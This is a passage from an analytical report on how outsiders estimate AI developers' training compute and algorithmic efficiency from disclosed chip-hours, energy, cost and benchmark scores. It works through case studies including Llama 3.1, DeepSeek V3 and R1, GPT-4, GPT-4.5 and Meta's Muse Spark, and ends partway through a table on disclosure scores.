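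Dividing the 30.84 million chip-hours by 16,384 chips gives a duration of about 78 days, if all the chips ran throughout. The 54 days mentioned in Meta's report is only the period over which its engineers counted interruptions. An outsider who mistook it for the whole run and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth too low.

Companies have reason to keep their utilisation rates secret because utilisation affects how much they can train with the chips they own. A developer that runs its chips at 50% utilisation needs 40% fewer chip-hours for the same FLOP than one at 30%. The difference comes from networking, software and how quickly engineers recover from failures. Someone who compares two companies by chip-hours alone can't tell whether utilisation or algorithmic efficiency accounts for the gap.

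Epoch AI leaves utilisation out of its main analysis of training compute trends because the data is so poor. The omission has little effect on field-wide trends. Epoch AI found that the product of chip speed, number of chips and training time grew about 4.3x a year, while training compute grew about 4.2x. But the same omission could make a single company look 1.7 times more or less efficient than it is.

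### Energy and emissions

An analyst can convert electricity use into chip-hours by dividing it by the power used per chip, including the chip's share of the server, network and cooling. An H100 alone is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for the building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. For Grok 4, Epoch AI used higher overheads but assumed that the average draw was three quarters of the peak, which gave about 1.3 kilowatts. Over an estimated 246 million H100-hours, that comes to 310 gigawatt-hours.

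These two values are close, so power per chip is a minor source of error if the reported energy covers the whole facility, but it often doesn't. Hugging Face's *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training* quotes Meta's paper on Llama 2, which used the chips' rated power and left out networking, the rest of the servers and cooling. Suppose a developer reports 40 gigawatt-hours for a run on H100 chips. That is about 31 million chip-hours if the figure covers the facility, or 57 million if it covers only the chips. With utilisation of 30–50%, the compute could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a threefold range.

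The amount of compute per unit of energy also depends on the type of chip. The European Commission assumes 300 trillion FLOP per second for the older A100, which is rated at up to 400 watts. For the same electricity, an A100 at its peak does about half as many operations as an H100. An energy total may also include more than the final run. Epoch AI says that companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs, so a company's annual electricity use is a poor guide to the compute used for any one model. An energy figure for a single named model, like the one on the EU's documentation form, is much more informative.

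Carbon emissions can also be used to estimate chip-hours. Microsoft's page lists emissions of 420, 2,040 and 8,930 tons for the three Llama 3.1 models, which works out to about 290 tons per million chip-hours for each. If Meta had published both figures for its smallest model but only emissions for its largest, readers could have calculated the missing hours. This works with location-based emissions, which reflect the average carbon intensity of the local grid. Meta's market-based emissions, which account for its clean energy purchases, are zero for all three models, so they can't be used to estimate compute.

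### Cost

Dividing a training cost by the price of a chip-hour gives chip-hours. Epoch AI uses a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It got the same total with a second method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adds the cost of electricity. At $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. If Meta had published only that figure, Epoch AI's prices would have implied 28 to 33 million chip-hours. Uncertainty about the price therefore adds less error than uncertainty about utilisation.

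As with energy, the larger errors come from what the total includes. An analyst who converted all $10 million that IBM spent on its small model into compute would overestimate the final pretraining run's compute fivefold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that a company can spend a lot on human-written data, which takes no compute, or very little on machine-generated data, which takes a great deal. They recommend that regulators set separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because developers could otherwise choose whichever kind of data kept them below the limit.

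### When a developer reports none of these

For models without any of this information, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, using a baseline curve to find the compute that would normally produce those scores. These estimates can't be used to measure efficiency, because the method assumes that the developer is about as efficient as the others on the curve. The multiplier would come out close to 1 whatever the developer had actually achieved. Epoch AI labels these estimates in its database and advises researchers who study the relation between benchmarks and compute to exclude them.

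## How reliable is the estimate for a single developer?

Even with a developer's exact FLOP total and good benchmark scores, an outsider can misjudge the developer's efficiency by a factor of about four. The evidence is from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, in which Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to separate developers' skill from the size of their models.

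### Multipliers for ten developers

Mertens and colleagues gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and calculated its training compute with the token formula. They then fitted one equation to all the models:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

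The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps rising steadily where the raw score flattens out. The period term covers improvements that all developers share, the developer term is the same for every model from one developer, and the model term captures whatever remains. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score from 30% to 49%, or from 50% to 69%.

Dividing a developer's term by the slope, 0.79, gives the base-10 logarithm of its compute multiplier. Microsoft's term of 1.407 gives a multiplier of 60.5 over the comparison group of small developers. The table lists the multipliers for all ten companies, with ranges calculated from the reported standard errors and the slope held fixed.

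| Developer | Multiplier over small developers | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too wide to establish whether these companies are more efficient than small developers. Their models are much larger than most of the others, so a slightly different slope would change their multipliers a great deal. The researchers also had to use rough estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI for large proprietary models, but their main conclusions held when they dropped the 16 models with such estimates.

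The narrow ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft are probably misleading. The standard errors treat each company as a single group, and this method can't measure how much a single company's average would differ if it had released different models.

The ranking also depends on which models are in the sample. In the full sample, Microsoft is 5.8 times as efficient as OpenAI, but among the 61 largest models from the ten companies, OpenAI is 3.3 times as efficient as Microsoft. Nvidia falls from first place to last in that smaller sample. A company's position in the table is therefore weak evidence about the efficiency of the models competitors care about most.

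### How far one model can mislead

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for about 32% of the variation in scores and the developer for about 14%. Another 47% comes from differences between individual models that compute, date and developer don't explain. Among the ten companies' models, one at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date.

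GPT-4.5, for example, was about 44 times less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. Judging OpenAI by GPT-4.5 alone would have made its methods look poor, although the model had the highest score in the data. Part of the gap may come from an error in GPT-4.5's compute, for which the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If multipliers follow a bell-shaped distribution on a log scale, the 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles means the typical error is a factor of about 4.3. The gap is 1.61 powers of ten and spans 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.63 powers of ten. If one model gives a multiplier of 3, its developer's usual multiplier is between 0.7 and 13 about two thirds of the time, and the 95% range is about 0.2 to 50.

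The best estimate of a developer's efficiency is also closer to the average than the estimate for one of its models. The ten companies' multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.46 powers of ten, so companies differ less from one another than models from the same company do. If one model looks three times as efficient as the average for major developers, most of that lead is probably specific to that model, and the best estimate for its developer is only about 1.5 times the average.

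Using more models would make the estimate more reliable. If their errors were independent, distinguishing a developer three times as efficient as average from an average one would take about seven models with known compute. But errors for one company's models are rarely independent, because the company tends to reuse data and count compute the same way.

Part of the factor of 4.3 reflects real differences between models. Some training runs go better than others, and a model specialised for coding may do poorly on academic questions. A competitor curious about one model would want to know about such differences, even if they are weak evidence of its developer's lasting advantage.

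Some of the spread is measurement error. Even for compute figures that Epoch AI's model database grades "confident", its best grade, the true value may be up to three times higher or lower. If the study's figures were that good on average, replacing them with exact ones would reduce the typical error only from a factor of 4.3 to about 3.6. If they were off by up to ten times, as Epoch AI's middle grade allows, measurement error alone could explain nearly the whole spread. Public data can't show which case is closer to the truth, so 4.3 is a rough guide to the error, and a reported FLOP figure might reduce it by a little or by a lot.

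### Distillation and synthetic data

Nvidia's high multiplier partly reflects models made from larger models. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made its Minitron models from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens. The researchers ran 1,024 samples of text through the large model to measure how much each part contributed, and removed the least important parts. They then retrained the rest on 94 billion tokens to reproduce the large model's predicted probabilities for each next token.

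The 8-billion-parameter Minitron scored 63.8% on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 8B, trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7%. By the token formula, retraining Minitron took 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP and training Nemotron-3 8B took 1.9 × 10²³, so Minitron appears to have scored higher with a fortieth of the compute.

But training the parent model had already taken 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and running it on the 94 billion retraining tokens to produce the probabilities took roughly another 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that their method reduces the compute for the whole family of three models by a factor of 1.8, which is far less than fortyfold because Nvidia still had to train the largest model from scratch.

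Mertens and colleagues appear to have counted only the retraining. They list the 4-billion-parameter Minitron at 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, which is what the formula gives for 4.2 billion parameters and 94 billion tokens. They use it as an example of how little compute a modest score now requires, because it passed 15% on MMLU-Pro with a fiftieth of the compute of Flan-UL2, an earlier Google model. But the parent model alone took about six times as much compute as Flan-UL2, so including it eliminates the saving.

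Leaving out the teacher's compute therefore makes a developer look more efficient than it is. Adding all of it to every student would make the developer look less efficient than it is, because one teacher can train many students and may be a product in its own right. No way of dividing the compute is obviously correct, and the choice can change the multiplier by a factor of a hundred or more.

Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, causes the same kind of error on a smaller scale. In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy staff, Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pretraining compute budget. Omitting this compute would raise phi-4's multiplier by a quarter to a third. The text came from OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o, whose training took far more compute, which no count for phi-4 includes.

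The teacher can also belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite a claim by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to train its own. Training on a competitor's outputs gives a company a high multiplier even if its methods are no better. Outsiders can rarely confirm that a company has done this. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu regard that as very weak evidence because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

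### Post-training and compute at answer time

A developer that reports only its pretraining compute looks more efficient than it is, and the overstatement grows with the compute it used for post-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the successful ones. Epoch AI puts the compute for that stage at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute, so leaving it out would inflate the multiplier by a factor of 1.2. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pretraining compute. If the two stages used equal compute, leaving out post-training would double the multiplier.

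The choice of baseline matters more. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute, but o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. An average developer of reasoning models would therefore get a multiplier of about 10 against a baseline of older models. A fair comparison requires a baseline of reasoning models from the same period.

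Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models, including o1, out of their data because they couldn't measure the compute these models use when answering. Their 41-fold spread therefore applies to an older kind of model. The error for current models, which nearly all reason at length, may well be larger.

Estimating FLOP from chip-hours leads to an error in the opposite direction. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, and Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 20% or less. Converting those chip-hours at the usual 30–50% would overestimate the FLOP by at least half and make the developer look less efficient than it is.

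Extra computation at answer time raises a model's scores without adding to its training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, its capability index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across the available thinking-effort settings. This is a sensible way to find the upper limit of a model's ability, but it attributes some of the gains from longer thinking to training. On the Rosetta Stone study's scale, if more thinking adds 0.1 to a model's capability, the calculated multiplier rises by a factor of about 1.8. Models with more settings also have more chances at a high score.

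Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without, and that software such as Claude Code improves a model's programming without further training. An analyst can reduce the error by testing every model without tools and with the same limit on answer length. Developers seldom publish such scores, so outsiders have to run the tests themselves.

### Training for the benchmark

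A developer can raise its scores, and therefore its multiplier, by training on material that resembles the test, even if the model improves little at anything else. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41 to 186, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly eightfold. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

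Combining many benchmarks helps if developers targeted only some of them, but not much if they prepared for all the popular ones. Outsiders can't tell how much each company prepared. New questions published after a model's release are a better check, as long as the analyst also tests the baseline models on them.

### Inconsistent counts

Developers can report different FLOP totals for the same training run. Chips often combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP. A developer that counts it as one reports half as much compute and appears twice as efficient. Casper and colleagues also note disagreement over whether a total should include abandoned branches of a run, repeated work, or the preparation of training data. A multiplier is too high if the developer's counting method gives a lower total than the baseline's method would, and too low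 if it gives a higher one.

A developer can also start from someone else's freely released model. Casper and colleagues would exclude the original training from the developer's compute count because open models are available to everyone. This would make an efficiency estimate nearly meaningless, since a developer could reach a high score with very little compute of its own, though it may suit a regulator. Most of the 809 models in the Mertens study are variants of existing models. The researchers gave each variant the training tokens of its base model, which largely avoids this problem but leaves out the compute for later changes.

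DeepSeek is probably at the bottom of the table partly because of how the study counted compute. The study puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁵, which is what the token formula gives for DeepSeek's published figures of 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and with that number the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times less. The overcount makes V3 look much less efficient than it was. Other mixture-of-experts models in the data may have the same problem, since the study's formula doesn't treat active parameters separately.

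### Gains that grow with scale

A multiplier also depends on how much compute the models used, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single multiplier with a function, f(C), which gives the multiplier at each amount of compute C. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C ÷ f(C).

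The fitted curves in the latest version of the paper imply that each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this advantage at about 77 times for compute levels common in 2017 and 352 times for those common in 2023. If two developers used identical methods but one used ten times as much compute, that developer would therefore look almost twice as efficient when measured against an LSTM baseline.

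The result also depends on the choice of baseline. The paper considers a series of larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers, over which the paper assumes a constant twofold gain.

The assumption of a constant gain may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. The estimated advantage is 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates disagree badly, but both are well above 2. Forethought also cites work in which filtering the training data helps small models and harms large ones, so some gains shrink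 with scale. It suspects that reinforcement learning works better at larger scales, but considers the evidence inconclusive.

The effect of scale usually makes a developer look more efficient than it is when its model is much larger than the baseline models, and an analyst may mistake this effect for skill. It also makes a multiplier a poor forecast of what others, especially smaller companies, would gain from the same methods.

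The Mertens study found little sign in benchmark scores that newer methods work better at scale. When the researchers let the slope change over time, it rose in later periods, as expected if the effect were real, but the change was well within the margin of error. They also found weak evidence that developers of smaller models are more efficient, perhaps because distillation and repeated experiments are easier with small models. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Gundlach and colleagues changed one method at a time in controlled experiments on tiny models, while Mertens and colleagues compared finished products that differ in many ways at once.

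### Could a rival do better?

A leading AI company has better information than public researchers, including a private baseline curve with exact compute figures and current methods. It can draw this curve from its own experiments, some of which train the same design at several sizes to see how performance improves. Experiments account for much of the compute spending that doesn't go to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of its total research and development compute spending in 2024, about $500 million of $5 billion. The shares at Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%.

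Curves relating performance to compute can be very precise. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores follow compute predictably within one model family, and less so across different designs and data. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, a simple curve explained at least 98% of the variation in performance within each design, and the final experiments took three days on eight older chips. The curves lose that precision when extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The researchers trained models of at most 29 million parameters, then extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% gave estimates from 485 to 35,860 times. A rival that has already trained a model about as large as its competitor's hardly needs to extrapolate.

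A rival can also test both models on private questions, without tools and with similar limits on answer length. This removes most of the error from benchmark preparation and some of the error from answer-time compute. Private experiments make the baseline more accurate, but the rival still can't tell whether the competitor used a teacher model, what the reported FLOP figure includes, or whether the run went unusually well.

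To cut the typical error from a factor of 4.3 to a factor of 2, the rival would have to remove more than three quarters of the variance behind it. This seems possible for two conventionally trained models of similar size and date, especially if much of the public spread is measurement error. It's much less likely if the competitor relied heavily on distillation. A company could check its own accuracy on open models with published compute, though it would have little reason to share the result.

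If its estimate were off by a factor of 2, a rival would still notice a tenfold efficiency gain, and probably a fourfold one. It would miss the gains of about 1.2 times that Amodei says companies find regularly, unless the developer had combined many of them.

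## What have developers disclosed, and what did outsiders conclude?

Until early 2023, developers often published enough about a large language model for anyone to calculate its training compute. For example, the token formula gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, based on its published parameter and token counts. Most leading American companies have since stopped publishing such numbers. Most developers that still do also release their models' weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download.

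### GPT-4 and the axis without units

OpenAI changed its practice with GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's exam results at length but gives no details about its size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models like GPT-4 but did not say how much each reason mattered. It planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

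The report does contain two graphs with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4's total equals 1. The first graph shows how well models of different sizes predict the next token in OpenAI's own code. The company fitted a curve to much smaller models, with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the prediction error, C is the compute, and a, b and c are constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately, and a similar method worked for most of a set of programming problems.

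Dividing every compute figure by GPT-4's total removes the information about efficiency. A developer that is twice as efficient needs half the compute to reach each level of error, so its curve has the same shape but is further to the left. On an axis where the largest model is always 1, the two curves would look identical. Readers can still see how steeply OpenAI's models improved with compute, but they can't tell how much compute OpenAI needed for any given result.

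Some outsiders tried to work backwards from the graph. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied an older scaling law to it, assuming that errors on code and on ordinary text are comparable, and got about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. The paper questioned whether OpenAI could have found so much text, and suggested that a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens was more realistic. By the token formula, the first estimate implies 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the second at most 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is more than 200 times less, so the graph was almost useless for estimating GPT-4's compute.

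### Llama 3.1 as a yardstick

In July 2024, Meta published the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B along with a long description of its methods. Some observers used these details to draw conclusions about companies that publish nothing. They argued that Meta had used conservative, well-known methods and about as much compute as the leading companies, and that its model was nearly as good as theirs. They concluded that the leading companies couldn't have secret methods that improved efficiency by much more than a factor of 2. They thought smaller companies couldn't have them either, because the leaders would already have copied anything that worked so well.

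The reasoning is sound if the compute figures really were similar. A company with the same compute as Meta and ten times its algorithmic efficiency would have had ten times its effective compute. That is a lead of about 0.39 on the Rosetta Stone study's scale, or more than eight months of progress at the frontier, which should have been easy to notice.

However, the observers didn't know how much compute the other companies had used. A company with a tenfold multiplier could have matched Llama 3.1's benchmark scores with a tenth of the compute, and outsiders couldn't have told from the scores. They could learn from Meta's disclosure only how much compute is enough to reach that level with public methods.

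### DeepSeek-V3

Five months later, DeepSeek (2024) reported that its V3 model matched Llama 3.1 405B with roughly a tenth of the compute. It published V3's total and active parameter counts, the number of training tokens, and a breakdown of the chip-hours. It reported training the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
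|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Adapting the model to longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that V3's reported training total excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also post-trained V3 on outputs from an R1-series model, and the total appears to exclude that model's compute.

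DeepSeek didn't give a FLOP total for V3, but the model's training tokens and active parameters imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI did the same calculation in January 2025 and compared the result with the chip-hours. It assumed a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, which implies utilisation of about 23%. That is below the usual 30–50%, so an estimate based only on chip-hours and normal utilisation would have overstated V3's compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2.

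Llama 3.1 405B took about 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar comparison in chip-hours, 30.84 million against 2.788 million, and describes Llama's performance as "comparable or worse". If the two models are equally capable, the compute ratio is V3's multiplier over Llama. The field's progress in the five months between the two models would account for a factor of about 1.6 at 3x a year, or 3.5 at 20x a year. By this measure, DeepSeek was roughly three to seven times as efficient as a typical developer.

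That estimate assumes Meta's methods were typical, but they may have been worse. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B also took about twice V3's compute and performed significantly worse. It attributes the gap to algorithmic progress, since the Llama model lacked many of the design features DeepSeek had adopted. DeepSeek had published some of the main ones in May 2024, before Llama 3.1 came out. V3 shows that Meta's compute was a poor guide to what a capable team needed, though it doesn't directly refute the earlier argument from Llama 3.1, which was about secret methods.

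*DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, also interpreted the figures as evidence of efficiency, calling V3 "extremely good on a per-FLOP comparison to peer models." It asked which of DeepSeek's many technical innovations had contributed most. The FLOP figure couldn't show this, but DeepSeek's detailed description of its methods gave readers a starting point for working it out.

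### Could outsiders believe the figures?

Many people doubted that V3 had cost so little. Epoch AI found the doubts implausible and thought the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. It was harder to explain why utilisation had been so low. The groups of parameters that each token activates usually sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI estimated that a single step of this exchange could take 11 days over DeepSeek's network, and all the steps together longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek reduced the delay by calculating and communicating at the same time, and by placing groups that often activate together on nearby chips.

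These checks show that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, but not that they are true. Amodei pointed out that outsiders can verify the size of a model with public weights but not the number of tokens it trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, V3's compute would double and its multiplier would halve, and nobody could detect this from the model file.

The $5.576 million figure also caused confusion because it covers only a single training run of V3. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared it to quoting the price of one component as the cost of an entire product. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware to date and had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Only the single run is relevant to estimating V3's algorithmic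 efficiency.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei's essay is an unusual case of a competitor publishing its interpretation of another company's compute figure. He concluded that DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, at a much lower cost, but without beating the normal trend. Epoch AI similarly estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading companies in efficiency.

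Amodei could make this comparison because he knew what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. He refused to publish the exact figure, but his argument implies an upper limit. He put the on-trend saving at eightfold and judged DeepSeek to be "on-trend at best and probably not even that". If he was comparing it with Sonnet, then Sonnet cost at most about eight times DeepSeek's $5.576 million, or $45 million. He also said that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", so the range is perhaps $20 million to $45 million. That is less than the roughly $62 million that Llama 3.1 405B would have cost at rental prices, even though DeepSeek's own tests placed Sonnet among the best models available.

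Anthropic could compare DeepSeek's published figures with its own exact records, while DeepSeek had only a rough range for Anthropic. When a company discloses its compute and its competitors don't, they can estimate its algorithmic efficiency better than it can estimate theirs.

### R1 and o1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025, and its paper didn't mention compute. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because a figure would have shown that it had more chips than people believed. Epoch AI estimated the compute from the training settings DeepSeek had published. It was least certain about how many questions and attempts each training step involved, and took those numbers from an earlier DeepSeek paper. It estimated that the first phase of reinforcement learning used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and its best guess for the whole cost of turning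 V3 into R1 was about $1 million.

DeepSeek later published its own figure in *Nature*, which was $294,000 according to OODA Loop's *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just $294,000 to train*. This must exclude the cost of training V3, which was far higher. If the figure covers the same stages as Epoch AI's guess, the guess was about 3.4 times too high. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* suggests that peer review vindicated the company against its doubters, but peer review is weak evidence here because reviewers don't normally audit a company's chip usage.

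The error hardly affects R1's total, since most of that compute went into V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, which had similar benchmark scores. For the o1 figure, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

Dividing the o1 figure by the R1 figure gives R1 a tenfold multiplier over o1, but this is much less reliable than the comparison with Llama. Epoch AI's least certain category of estimates allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. If the o1 figure is that uncertain, R1's multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 300. By not disclosing o1's training compute, OpenAI concealed its own efficiency and also made it impossible for outsiders to measure DeepSeek's efficiency relative to OpenAI's.

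### Markets and governments

Nvidia's shares fell 17% in January 2025, about a month after DeepSeek published V3's compute figures. Technical readers had noticed the figures in December, but investors reacted only after DeepSeek released R1 and, as NBC DFW reported, its app reached the top of Apple's App Store. The timing suggests that the figures had little effect on markets until a popular product drew attention to them.

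People who accepted the figures still disagreed about what they meant for policy. Amodei argued that export controls on chips had become more important, because efficiency gains lead companies to train better models with the same money, and China would need millions of chips to keep up. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited resources more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concluded that even the most effective controls couldn't completely stop a country's models from improving.

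V3's efficiency multiplier measures how much compute DeepSeek saved, so it doesn't settle the disagreement over why DeepSeek made those savings and what it could have done with more chips. Both sides could cite DeepSeek's chief executive in support, since he said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

### Ratios without totals

Some companies that keep their compute secret still announce how much their efficiency has improved. Meta did this in April 2026 for Muse Spark, which it kept closed after years of releasing the weights of its Llama models. Meta claimed it could match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute". To measure this, it trained a series of small models with its new methods, fitted a scaling law to them, and compared the FLOP needed to reach a set level of performance.

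Meta claimed a compute multiplier of more than 10 for Muse Spark without publishing the model's training compute. *Life After Llama*, a news analysis, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* adds that the launch materials gave no training FLOP, cluster size or training duration.

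Meta's reported efficiency gain over Maverick is impressive only if Maverick was itself efficient. Maverick came out about a year before Muse Spark, and a typical developer might have improved by 3 to 20 times in that period. If the typical gain was 6x, Meta gained somewhat on the field, but if it was 20x, Meta fell behind. The measurement also comes from small models, and some methods become more or less useful at larger scales. Fortune (2026) reported the figure as the company's claim, alongside a description of its reinforcement learning gains as "smooth, predictable" that included no number.

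OpenAI made a similar but vaguer claim about GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* quotes the original system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, which claimed an improvement on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". The same sentence called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model", a description that OpenAI left out of the updated card, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*. The sentence doesn't specify whether the efficiency gain was in training or running the model. GPT-4.5 cost customers $150 per million output tokens, two and a half times o1's price, so a large saving in running costs seems unlikely, though prices also include a margin.

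If the claim was about training, outsiders can combine it with benchmark scores to estimate how much compute the new model used:

new compute ÷ baseline compute = exp(ΔC/k) ÷ multiplier

GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 above the original GPT-4 on the Rosetta Stone scale. With k at 0.168, that implies about 18 times GPT-4's effective compute. If the multiplier were 10, GPT-4.5 would have used only about 1.9 times as much actual compute, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9 times across the three Llama families. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, another news analysis, inferred from a remark by OpenAI that the model might have used ten times the compute of its predecessor. The outside estimate in the Mertens study, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is hundreds of times higher than 10²⁵, the level that GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass. These estimates can't all be right, and the ratio alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

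A ratio therefore reveals more when outsiders can examine the baseline. GPT-4's compute is secret, so competitors learn little about how OpenAI compares with them from a tenfold gain over it. Maverick's weights are public, so rivals can test it, count its active parameters and compare it with their own models. They can then use Meta's ratio to roughly estimate Muse Spark's efficiency. Meta published the ratio anyway, which suggests that companies don't always keep the size of an efficiency gain secret, particularly when it makes them look good.

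### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that only 2 of 13 companies published the compute used for their final training run. Islam and Zaman (2026) call this a reversal in *What Carries Forward?*, since the index had recorded improvements in 2024. They applied 24 of the index's criteria to the pretraining of 41 models or groups of models, all with public weights, by checking each developer's technical reports and other official documents.

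Only two of the 41 met the criterion for training compute, which requires a figure and an explanation of how the developer measured or estimated it. They were OLMo 2, whose developer also releases the family's training data and code, and Cerebras-GPT. Llama 3.1 scored zero because Meta stated a figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without explaining the calculation. DeepSeek-V3 also scored zero, even though DeepSeek disclosed its training tokens, active parameters and chip-hours.

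Compute is less secret than the low count suggests. Of the 41 entries, 37 disclosed the size of their training data, and anyone can count the parameters of a model with public weights. Outsiders can estimate compute for most of these models with the token formula, as long as the reported size counts every token the model processed, including repeats. The scores are a better measure of how carefully developers document their work than of how much outsiders can find out.

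The same caution applies to DeepSeek, whose score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 over six releases.

| Release | Score | Change from the previous release |
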